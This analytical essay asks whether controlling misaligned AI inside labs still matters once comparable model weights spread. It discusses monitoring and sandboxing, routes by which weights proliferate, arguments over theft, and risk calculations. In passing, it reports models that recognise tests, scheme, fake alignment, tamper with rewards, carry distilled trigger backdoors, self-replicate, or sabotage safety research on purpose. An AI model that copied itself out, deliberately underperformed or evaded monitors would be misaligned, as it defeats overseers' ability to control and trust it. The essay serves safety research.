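# Whether controlling misaligned AI models inside labs still matters once comparable model weights spread

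## What a lab can control, and how models spread beyond it

Lab-level control is a set of measures that an AI developer applies to a model on its own computers, on the assumption that the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The developer monitors what the model does, confines it to isolated computing environments and limits the systems it can reach. These measures cover only models running on the developer's computers. Suppose a lab suspects that its best model is misaligned, runs it under these controls, and nothing goes wrong. Some months later, another company publishes an equally capable model. Anyone can download it, and some people will run it without any controls. People who work on AI safety disagree about what the lab's precautions achieved in that case, other than a few months without incident.

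### Weights, and who holds them

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and they encode whatever the model can do. Nearly all the expense is in producing this file. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Recreating a model from scratch requires money, data and know-how, whereas someone with a copy of the weights needs chips to run it on and the model's architecture, the layout that the weights fit into. A skilled person may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

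In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes the same gap in terms of hardware. A frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive.

Developers choose how much access to their models to give outsiders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through apps and paid programming interfaces, to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching some level of capability and open-weight models reaching it. The report put the lag at less than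 a year in February 2026.

### Misalignment, and guarding against it

Developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. First, developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, a model may learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A lab that suspects either problem in a frontier model may be unable to confirm it or rule it out, because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested and can behave differently in tests.

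Labs use control measures because they cannot be sure a model is aligned. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence. The first is training, which is meant to produce a model without harmful aims. The second is a set of measures around the model that are meant to prevent severe harm if training fails. These measures borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, which is given only the access its work requires and is checked on how it uses that access.

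In practice, controlling a model means monitoring it, using people or other models; sandboxing it, which is running it in an environment cut off from systems it doesn't need; limiting the files, credentials and computing power it can reach; and being able to withdraw it. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) consider labs where AI agents do most of the research and engineering. They ask such labs for tools that reveal when agents use large amounts of computing power for unauthorised purposes, and for a plan to restrict or shut down the agents if that happens. Unless the lab has strong evidence that its agents are trustworthy, these measures have to work even if the agents are actively trying to get round them.

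### What stays behind and what travels

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cap the rate of use, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update turned out to flatter users excessively and to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

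Anyone who holds a copy of the model can build their own safeguards, but the original lab has no say in whether they do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as a transfer of the capacity for oversight from the developer to everyone downstream, some of whom will use it and some of whom will turn off the safeguards that came with the model.

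Other properties are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has them. They include the model's values, its habit of refusing certain requests, and gaps in its knowledge where the developer kept a subject out of the training data. Anyone who has the weights can change all of these by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them onerous. Removing a whole area of science from the training data does leave a fairly durable gap, but filtering the data to instil a simpler tendency, such as refusing harmful requests, has a less durable effect.

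This is the less convenient result for a lab worried about misalignment, because good values are a tendency rather than a gap in knowledge. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments dealt with refusals and toxic language, not a model's aims. People who remove refusals usually do it on purpose, but few would deliberately give a model aims that conflict with their own. They could still do it by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets has unintentionally weakened safeguards. And if the model a lab is guarding is already misaligned, every exact copy of it is misaligned too.

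### Five routes out of the lab

Proliferation is the spread of a model, or of equal capability, to people whom its developer does not supervise. The simplest route is deliberate release, and a lab controls only its own releases. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. Hosting sites can take a model down, but according to Bengio and colleagues, this hinders casual users and does little to stop a motivated person who can find a copy elsewhere.

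A model's weights can also spread through theft, and by 2024 RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model. Some security improvements are quick, but Bengio and colleagues think others, such as securing buildings and the hardware supply chain, would likely take years. They add that a thief lacks a company's legal, commercial and reputational reasons for caution. Deleting a dangerous model may not remove every copy, because ordinary training leaves many copies and intermediate versions across many chips. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to an outsider that all of them are gone.

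In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", without needing the teacher's weights. If the teacher is a rival's closed model, the developer can collect the outputs through ordinary-looking use of the rival's service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the company's countermeasures: software that detects suspicious use, stricter account checks, information sharing with other firms, and work on making outputs less useful for training. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, also warns that a model copied this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

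Experiments from 2026 partly support this. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. But students can also pick up a teacher's attitudes. In *Imprinting* (2026), a student of a teacher that accepted a risk of harm to people accepted that risk too, while a student of a more cautious teacher chose the safer option. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers planted a hidden behaviour in the teacher, which made it refuse only when a particular trigger appeared. Students trained on the teacher's text alone inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the probabilities behind each word inherited substantially more. Outsiders using a company's service normally see little more than the text, so distillation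 by this route may be less likely to pass on hidden behaviour than general attitudes. It is unknown whether any of these findings hold for unplanned misalignment in a frontier model. If the teacher was misaligned, a student that lost the teacher's refusals but kept its attitudes would be a poor outcome.

Independent catch-up, in which another developer trains an equally good model of its own, needs no access to the lab. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. Even at the slow end, the same capability takes a ninth of the computing power after two years. A lab can try to keep its methods secret, but methods are harder to protect than weights because they sit in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that a short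 conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some of them away. Its main remedy is to divide knowledge among staff, which restricts ordinary research at the highest levels of protection.

The remaining route is for a model to copy itself out of the lab. Clymer and colleagues treat this as a form of proliferation alongside theft, and worry that an escaped model could keep improving itself for months before it became dangerous. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of the process. Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported that open-weight models had copied themselves to other machines in a test, and that some of the copies had then copied themselves again. The models had been told to do this, so the test doesn't show whether they would try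 it on their own. The machines were also poorly defended and the weights were already public, whereas getting guarded weights out of a frontier lab is harder.

| Route | What the lab can do about it | What still holds for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Keep its own weights closed, or release in stages; filter the training data beforehand | Values, refusals and gaps in knowledge, until the holder retrains the model |
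| Theft | Security around the weights; limits on who can reach them | Values, refusals and gaps in knowledge, until the holder retrains the model |
| Distillation | Checks on accounts; detection of suspicious use; withdrawal of access | Possibly some of the teacher's leanings; refusals are unreliable |
| Independent catch-up | Secrecy about methods | Nothing; the new model has whatever values its own training produced |
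| A model copying itself out | Monitoring, sandboxing, limits on access and computing power; security around the weights | The model's aims, including the unwanted ones |

Lab-level control measures apply mainly to the bottom row. They can stop a misaligned model from itself spreading beyond the lab, but they give the lab no control over a competitor's research. The routes can also combine. In the example of the guarded model, the lab's own weights never left the lab, but a rival caught up, perhaps with some help from distillation, and then released its own model. That model may or may not be misaligned, and the lab's suspicions about its own model are only weak evidence either way.

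### Misuse and loss of control

The spread of models can lead to two different harms. In misuse, a person uses a model to hurt others and the model complies. In loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The model's holder is then among the victims. Researchers most often discuss misalignment as the cause, although *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control in many other ways. Both harms can occur in one event, for example if someone instructs a model to escape human oversight.

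Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control requires three things: a model with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Control inside a lab limits the opportunity without changing the capabilities or the propensity. Once the weights of a comparable model spread, everyone who holds a copy decides how much opportunity to give it.

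The value of lab-level control therefore depends on the risk of loss of control, but much of the available evidence on the spread of models concerns misuse. Tse and colleagues' framework, produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, covers misuse and accidents. It leaves out loss of control on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. That may be because the added risk is small, or because hardly anyone has found a way to measure it. The framework does list, among accidents, the chance that a flaw such as an ability to game monitoring spreads from one open model into the many products built on it. Barnett is much more pessimistic, arguing that a released model able to run and copy itself without human help could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down if it were dangerous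 enough, but this is an argument about future systems, not a measurement. Studies of misuse help partly, because the lag before comparable weights spread and the ease of retraining a copy matter for both harms. They provide little evidence on whether a misaligned model run by someone outside the lab would act on its aims, or how far it would get.

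## The argument that control is useless once weights are stolen, and the replies

In November 2024 the AI safety researcher Dan Braun argued that controlling a model inside a lab does little good if someone can steal it. His argument has three premises. The first is that a model dangerous enough to need controlling is also valuable enough to steal. The second is that labs cannot keep their weights from the strongest attackers, the intelligence services of large states. The third is that a lab's controls don't apply to a stolen copy, because the thief runs it on other computers. If all three are true, even perfect control makes only the lab's own copy safe.

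The first premise is plausible because the same abilities make a model both dangerous and useful. A government would want a model that can break into networks or do AI research without help. But Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how to build the next model. The exceptions are models that keep learning while in use or were trained on the company's internal documents, since a thief could get trade secrets by asking them. He adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. Theft is also worth less when a comparable open-weight model is only months away, but that doesn't answer the argument against control, because uncontrolled copies would then spread without a theft.

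The second premise has wide support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights from top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand such attackers, though nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights by December 2025. But the premise is about what labs have done so far. A talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* agrees that the labs are behind but calls the problem quite solvable, because unlike alignment it needs no new fundamental science.

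Competition may discourage companies from tightening security. According to Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, a company that greatly tightens its security while its competitors don't will slow its own research and product releases. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the work. A company may also face no consequences for a hack if the public never learns of it. Braun's second premise is therefore likely to stay true for as long as each company bears the drawbacks of tighter security alone.

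The third premise is close to true by definition, except that a thief could set up its own controls. A government would have good reason to do so, since it wouldn't want a stolen system working against it. But it may not know there is cause for concern, because the lab's grounds for suspicion are in its test results and monitoring records, which a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get.

Under this argument, control therefore still helps if security improves before the dangerous models arrive, or if whoever steals the model also guards against it. It also helps if the worst danger comes before the theft, or from something that only the lab's own copy can do. Most replies to Braun concern these last two possibilities.

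### Which safety measures survive a theft

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, has made the stronger claim that "approximately nothing else matters" if the leading lab can't stop critical models from leaking to actors who will deploy them carelessly. He sorts safety techniques by whether they would still work after a leak. Alignment would, because the new holder has little reason to reverse it. Unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, might too, but trained refusals and control would not. A lab with poor security would therefore have to build a model that is safe even if stolen, which Stein-Perlman considers much harder than building one the lab can deploy safely.

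Some people objected that several problems might each be enough to cause a disaster, such as never learning how to align AI systems far more capable than people. If so, preventing disaster requires solving all of them, and poor security would make other safety work insufficient but not irrelevant. This objection seems right, and it applies to Braun too. But it is a weak defence of control, because control would not prevent a disaster if other necessary measures were missing.

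Another objection was that the leading labs are not much more careful than the thieves. On this view, every developer likely to build highly capable systems will scale them up about as fast as it can, so a leak adds more careless developers to a world that already has some. That makes leaks less worrying, but it also makes control less promising, since a lab in such a hurry is unlikely to control its models well.

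A third group thought the danger lies mainly with whoever first trains a model past some threshold, because a thief is always behind. The reply was that a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends. The lag depends on when the theft happens and how long the lab takes to produce a better model, and it could be almost zero.

### What the lab still needs from its own copy

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which did much of the early research on AI control, replies to Braun that a lab still has to manage its own copy of the model after a theft. The lab needs honest work from that copy and must stop it from gaining power inside the company. The lab also benefits from any delay before others have the same model.

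A common plan for making later models safe is to have AI systems do much of the research, so labs need honest work from them. A misaligned model might do that research badly on purpose, and a lab that couldn't tell would use faulty advice to train its next model. Control is meant to let the lab use a model it doesn't trust. A stolen copy elsewhere makes control more urgent, since the lab has less time to find safety methods that work.

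Critics doubt that safety research by controlled AI systems would be enough. They argue that systems that speed up safety research also speed up research on making AI more capable, so safety research never catches up without an agreement to pause. Supporters reply that things would be even worse if the systems could get away with deceiving their users. Both points can be true, because control can improve the quality of the safety research a lab gets but can't ensure that there is enough of it in time.

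People also disagree about how much useful safety research a model working against its developers could provide. It is much harder to tell whether a model is steering a team towards an unpromising line of research than to check computer code. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a strategy for a cautious company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months, accepts that above some level of capability, either the model can defeat the control measures or the measures are too burdensome for the work they yield. It also predicts that human understanding will become the bottleneck, because people would have to hold back a very capable model's research until they understood it well enough to know it was correct. Greenblatt's reply is therefore most convincing for models not much more capable than human researchers, on tasks whose results people can check.

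His point about power inside the company depends on the lab's copy having more access and computing power than the thief's. The lab's copy may help write the company's code, manage its computers and train its successor. If it ran unmonitored, with wide permissions and a large share of the company's computing power, the company's own safety research might not be able to repair the damage. A stolen copy starts with only what the thief gives it, which for a criminal group may be a small cluster of chips. A state with large data centres could give its copy far more, making the two copies about equally dangerous. The reply therefore applies better to leaks to small groups than to the state attackers Braun had in mind.

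The two points also affect which control measures are worth keeping. If a rival state already has the weights, preventing a model from copying itself out of the lab loses much of its purpose, while protecting the lab's research from its own model loses much less. Supporters of control have themselves said that preventing escape isn't that high a priority in relatively desperate situations.

### Delay, and what might follow a theft

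Delay helps because a stolen model becomes outdated. In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario published in April 2025, China steals the weights of an American company's best model in February 2027. The Chinese developer has to scramble to run it efficiently, and by March the American company is already developing a better one. If the thief has to steal each new model, the lab's safety work on its newest one has some time to take effect. In the scenario, an AI system monitoring network traffic notices the theft too late to prevent it. Even late detection has some value, because a lab needs to know how far ahead it is to decide how much time to spend on safety.

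The roadmap shows how a lab might use such a delay. The company would keep developing its models until they could take over safety research, then pause and spend most of its lead making them trustworthy. Before the pause, it would accept some risk of losing control of its models to gain more time later. So even people who rely on control don't want to maximize it at every stage. The roadmap describes takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of its own plan. A theft during the pause would make things worse by shrinking the lead that allows the company to pause.

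In Greenblatt's scenario, by contrast, China steals the model and then both sides slow down. Control would become more valuable, because people would spend longer working with models they don't fully trust. Each side would have a copy, and neither government would gain from letting its own escape.

There are reasons to think a slowdown could follow. According to the roadmap, if a rival's progress comes mainly from leaked models and methods, the leader loses almost nothing by slowing down early, because the rival then has less to copy. The leader could go as fast as the rival would have gone without help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, takes a similar view in an August 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China as well. He also thinks the United States should regulate at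 home first and then invite China to match it.

But a theft could also make the race worse. In *AI 2027*, the American president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on the Chinese developer. They do no serious immediate damage because China has been moving its AI computing into a hardened site. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could wipe out years of technological advantage and intensify the race.

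In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) describe one way this could happen, using a mathematical model of when a state will deploy a risky technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state holds off unless it catches up with the leader. Theft is a quick way to catch up, so it could remove this restraint even between countries that are not bitter enemies.

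A shared fear of losing control of AI may not be enough to produce an agreement either. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the American and Chinese governments could both reasonably have this fear and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Washington would find it hard to accept terms that let China catch up, and Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. A theft would settle part of this disagreement by narrowing the gap between the two sides, but it would hardly make the victim more willing to sign.

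None of this is strong evidence. One source is fiction, another is a theoretical model, and there is no known case in which a state stole a frontier model and both sides then had to decide what to do. A slowdown after a theft is possible, and control would matter a good deal if one happened, but the case for control shouldn't depend on it.

### Competing with careless developers

Another reply is that uncontrolled copies will exist, but careful developers might outcompete them. If these developers start with most of the world's computing power, and safety measures add little cost or delay, they might keep most of the power even if some rogue systems exist. This added cost or delay is called the safety tax. The term comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who used it for the added cost of deploying an aligned AI system rather than an equally good unaligned one.

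Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled such a competition in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, so a developer with three times the performance of its only rival wins three times out of four. Spending on safety makes a disaster less likely. The safety tax measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. The model's solution is the point at which no developer would gain by changing its own spending.

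In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy doesn't reliably help and can do harm. When safety is expensive, helping the weaker developer catch up makes things worse, since both then cut corners to win. A theft of weights resembles that kind of help, so by the model's logic it would do the most damage when safety is expensive, which is also when careful developers are least able to outcompete careless ones. These results describe an imaginary market with two or more rational players and are not measurements of real companies.

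The reply also assumes that attack isn't much easier than defence. Holding nine-tenths of the world's computing power offers little protection if a rogue system with the remaining tenth can do irreparable harm. Control also adds to the safety tax, because monitoring a model and limiting what it can reach both slow work down. According to the roadmap, a leader slowed too much by safety measures could lose to competitors that take none. The reply is therefore weaker the more control slows the leader down.

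The same cost determines whether anything the lab learns will help with copies elsewhere. The roadmap suggests that if the lab finds a cheap way to align its models, it could give the method to its competitors, who would use it. If the method is expensive, competitors who are racing hard will ignore it, and their systems will probably go rogue. The lab would then have to stay ahead of those competitors, or stop them through regulation or sabotage.

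Finally, some people answer Braun that theft undermines alignment work as well. A thief can retrain a stolen model, and a rival who steals only methods inherits no alignment. This is a fair reply to anyone who would drop control in favour of alignment only because of theft. But theft undermines control more, because an aligned model stays aligned if the thief leaves it unchanged, while a controlled model stops being controlled as soon as it leaves the lab. This reply also doesn't show that control is useful.

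### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how these replies fit together. Suppose there is a 10% risk that the lab's own copy causes a disaster, and that control cuts this to 2%. Suppose also that once comparable weights have spread, there is a 20% risk of a disaster somewhere outside the lab. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is the product of the chances of avoiding each, so

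total risk = 1 − (1 − inside risk) × (1 − outside risk).

Jensen and colleagues combine risks from different developers this way in the main version of their model. The table gives results for the invented numbers, along with two variations.

| Situation | Inside risk | Outside risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Control | 2% | 20% | 21.6% |
| No control, and the outside is very dangerous | 10% | 90% | 91% |
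| Control, and the outside is very dangerous | 2% | 90% | 90.2% |
| Control, and its products help to cut outside risk | 2% | 12% | about 13.8% |

Control lowers the inside risk by eight percentage points in every case, but this matters only if no disaster happens elsewhere, so control helps less as the outside risk rises. It lowers the total risk by 6.4 points when the outside risk is 20%, but by only 0.8 points when the outside risk is 90%. Braun is in effect describing a world like the second one.

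In the last row, the lab has used its controlled models to produce something that makes other people's copies less dangerous, such as a cheap alignment method or better defences against attack. This lowers the total by a further 7.8 points, more than control did directly. The benefit doesn't shrink when the outside world is more dangerous. If the outside risk fell from 90% to 82%, the total would again drop by about 7.8 points, nearly ten times the 0.8 points that control removes by protecting the lab alone. A lab that expects its models to spread should therefore judge its control measures largely by the work they make possible and by whether anyone outside will use the results.

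Assuming that the two risks are independent makes control look more useful. A stolen copy has the same aims as the original, so a model that would cause a disaster inside the lab is more likely than most to cause one outside. In the extreme case, it causes one outside whenever it would have caused one inside. The 10% risk inside the lab then adds nothing to the 20% risk outside, and the total is 20% with or without control. Independence is a better assumption for a rival's separately trained model, although similar training methods could produce similar faults.

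Jensen and colleagues also consider a world in which only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Suppose a careful lab and a careless rival each have an even chance of winning, with the same risks as before. The total risk is then the average of their two risks, which is 15% without control and 11% with it. But control could slow the careful lab down. If that reduced its chance of winning to below about 28%, the total risk would exceed 15%, making control worse than no control.

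### Whether control encourages riskier development

The example so far assumes that control doesn't change anyone's behavior. Critics say it would lead labs to take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. A company that trusts its monitoring might deploy a model it would otherwise have held back, or build the next one sooner.

The model by Jensen and colleagues contains a simple version of it, in which developers who believe safety is cheap conclude that they don't need to spend as much on it. If control really has made safety cheaper, a developer who saves some of the money may still end up safer than before. The harm comes when a developer overestimates how well its control works, which is a real possibility because a lab can't easily test its measures against a model that recognises tests.

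In the worked example, risk compensation would have to be fairly large to cancel the benefit of control. If the lab's bolder behaviour raised its inside risk from 2% to 5%, the total would be 24%, still below the original 28%. It would be worse if the whole field sped up in response, because that would raise the outside risk. With inside risk at 2%, the total passes 28% once outside risk rises from 20% to about 26.5%. If outside risk is already 90%, an increase of less than one point is enough to cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore strongest in the situation Braun describes, where the direct benefit of control is already small.

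In an experiment on such races, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could choose a faster and better-paid but unsafe way to develop. They chose it often in every version of the game, including the one with the highest maximum risk to the player, 0.9. If people take the unsafe option even when the risk can be that high, then competition explains much of their unsafe behaviour, and there is less caution for a safety measure to reduce. But this was an idealised game, and a lab's board may respond to danger differently.

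A related objection is that control prevents useful accidents. Aviation became safer partly because crashes forced governments to act, and an early, limited AI failure in public might do the same. The critics argue that with good control, only the lab's safety team would see the evidence, and the company might do little about it. The failures that did get past control would come from more capable models and be harder to survive.

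Supporters of control reply that the most dangerous behaviour wouldn't show up in public. If a misaligned model is quietly spoiling a company's research, only that company could catch it. They think a weak model with almost no chance of taking over is unlikely to escape, cause obvious damage and alarm the world. Critics expect incidents to range fairly smoothly from small to catastrophic and think control mainly removes the smaller ones, but no one has the data to settle the disagreement.

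The spread of weights weakens this objection. If comparable open-weight models are already in public use, they can cause visible accidents whether or not the lab controls its own copy, so the public would get most of the same warnings either way. The objection applies mainly to abilities that only the lab has, until others gain them.

Similar complaints apply to security, which Stein-Perlman would put first. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much advantage by paying to train one. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build human-level AI could dominate the others, so all of them would have reason to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* makes the same point about rival countries, but presents it only as a plausible side effect and doesn't conclude that better security is harmful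 on balance. If the point is right, Braun's second premise has an unexpected benefit, because a lab that expects to lose its model to a rival has less to gain by hurrying to build it.

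## Whether dangerous capability appears only at the frontier

Lab-level control would matter most if humans could lose control of a model only at the leading labs. Many researchers who work on control think this is roughly true. In August 2024, Andrew Dickson visited Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and asked several of them why nearly all their work concerned models inside frontier labs when capable open-weight models were spreading. He describes their answers in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), and calls the position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem".

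If the best closed models stay well ahead of the best open ones, any loss of control will threaten a lab first. Once it does, people will have until the open models catch up to decide what to do about them. In the version of this argument that Dickson attacks, labs would then stop publishing weights, by choice or because governments forced them to, so models capable of causing loss of control would never be available outside the labs. Controlling models inside the labs would therefore address almost all of the danger.

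Dickson is a critic recalling private conversations, so his summary may be simpler than what any one of these researchers believes. But the position has practical appeal because it leaves only a handful of companies to watch. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi grants that regulation and certification are probably easier with a stable group of large companies, and that it is useful to have someone to hold liable when a model breaks into your system.

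### Why the largest spenders get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the most careful account of why danger should appear at the frontier first and then spread. Their model begins with a developer who spends an amount of money, i, on training. The state of chip technology determines how many computing operations, b, that money buys, so b = f_h(i). The state of AI methods determines how good a model those operations produce, so its performance is p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives

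p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A capability is something useful or dangerous that a model can do once its performance is high enough. A capability may appear quite suddenly.

Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so the same money buys more performance every year. The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer can also reach a higher level on the same budget, which they call the performance effect. The largest spenders benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they reach new capabilities first and have advanced further by the time other developers reach the same capabilities.

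Costs can fall very fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. Pilz and colleagues also cite estimates that the computation AI chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years, and that better methods halve the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these imply a fall of about 160-fold over four years, close to the observed one. The cost of training language models may not fall at the same rate.

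To illustrate the spread with invented numbers, suppose a dangerous capability initially costs $4 billion to reach and the cost falls by three quarters each year, about as fast as it did for the image classifier.

| Developer | Budget for training | Reaches the capability | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $1 billion | Year 1 | None |
| Mid-sized company | $60 million | Year 3 | 2 years |
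| Group of hobbyists | $1 million | Year 6 | 5 years |

A developer trails the leader by log(R) / log(g) years, where R is how many times more the leader spends and g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. This lag stays the same as long as the ratio of their budgets does. The leader also keeps advancing, and by year 6 its $1 billion buys what would have cost about $1 trillion in year 1.

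In practice, leading developers have increased their spending faster than everyone else, which lengthens the lag. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading developers also keep their best methods to themselves, and some design their own chips.

The table assumes that everyone trains their own models. If the mid-sized company publishes its weights in year 3, the hobbyists get the capability then instead of in year 6. The "mainly a labs problem" view therefore depends on how far the leader is ahead of the most capable developer willing to publish its weights, which may be a large company with plenty of chips.

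Pilz and colleagues also give two reasons why danger may not be noticed at the frontier first. First, some dangerous abilities could come from specialised models that need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. This matters less for loss of control, which most writers expect from general-purpose models. The second reason is more relevant to loss of control. Developers may overlook an ability in their own model and learn of it only after that model, or one like it, is in wide use.

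### Whether anyone would act on a warning

Even if the danger appears in a lab first, the lab has to recognise it and tell others, and they have to respond. Dickson thinks this process could fail at four points.

Labs might keep quiet about alarming results, which they would have commercial reasons not to publish. When Dickson wrote in early 2025, Anthropic's safety policy probably made the strongest promises on disclosure. It committed the company to publishing summaries of its tests and safeguards for deployed models, but not for models still in development. Dickson adds that employees' complaints in 2024 cast doubt on whether labs would keep their promises. This doesn't show that a lab has hidden a serious problem, but it does show that the view relied on a kind of openness that no lab had promised.

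Researchers also disagreed about what would count as a serious warning. By then several experiments had caught models scheming, pretending to be aligned or tampering with their own rewards, in settings designed to bring out such behaviour. Researchers disputed how much this mattered, and Dickson saw almost no concern among senior policymakers. He quotes Buck Shlegeris, a leading researcher on AI control, who doubted that catching a model trying to escape would persuade developers to slow down. Shlegeris had watched experts disagree even about what was in the text of a Californian AI bill. Monitoring can give a lab evidence of misalignment, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to stop a release.

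One company that keeps releasing open models is enough to undo every other company's restraint. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued that open models should be safer even against unintended harms, including models that copy themselves, because more people can inspect them. Dickson lists DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba as holding a similar position. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a case in which a developer justified an open release by its own internal standards, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. They may have judged their models safe, but there is no shared standard that would let an outsider check.

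That leaves governments, which had made no commitment to restrict open models even if these became dangerous. California's bill SB 1047 had fairly modest provisions on open models and still met fierce opposition from companies such as IBM and Meta. Dickson argues that an effective restriction would also have to be global, because developers could move to any country that didn't join. Governments would have to negotiate it within the lag, which he put at about a year, and then stop people from sharing files that fit on a hard drive. He thinks this might take severe penalties and intrusive surveillance, neither of which he supports, and he points out that people still find pirated films despite decades of laws against them.

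The politics were not much easier by August 2026, when Scott Alexander wrote *Open Questions On Open Weights* for Astral Codex Ten. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, had just signed a letter supporting open weights. Parts of the US administration leaned against open weights because the best open models were Chinese, but they hadn't asked for a full ban.

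Alexander nevertheless expects governments to act once something goes wrong. He says they hate preparing for disasters but tend to overreact after the first small one, which he calls a foreshock. He thinks criminals using open models to hack companies, or to carry out a slightly deadlier anthrax attack, would provoke a ban long before anyone could wipe out whole towns. So he would rather wait than spend political effort on a ban now.

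This is a sensible argument about misuse, because criminals vary in skill and many would fail early and publicly. Alexander doesn't extend it to a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which he expects would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. If he is right, a government that waited for a small takeover attempt before acting might never see one, and people who hold the "mainly a labs problem" view have to rely on evidence from inside labs, where Dickson's objections about disclosure and disagreement are hardest to answer.

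The objections seriously weaken the claim that dangerous models will never become available outside the labs, but they give much less reason to think that open models will be dangerous as soon as closed ones are. Closed models would still become dangerous some time before open ones, even if governments and companies wasted that time.

### When a lead contains danger and when it only delays it

The value of the interval depends on what makes a model dangerous. Danger may be absolute, meaning that a model above some level of capability can cause a catastrophe no matter what models anyone else has. Or it may be relative, meaning that a model can cause a catastrophe only if it isn't too far behind the models used for defence.

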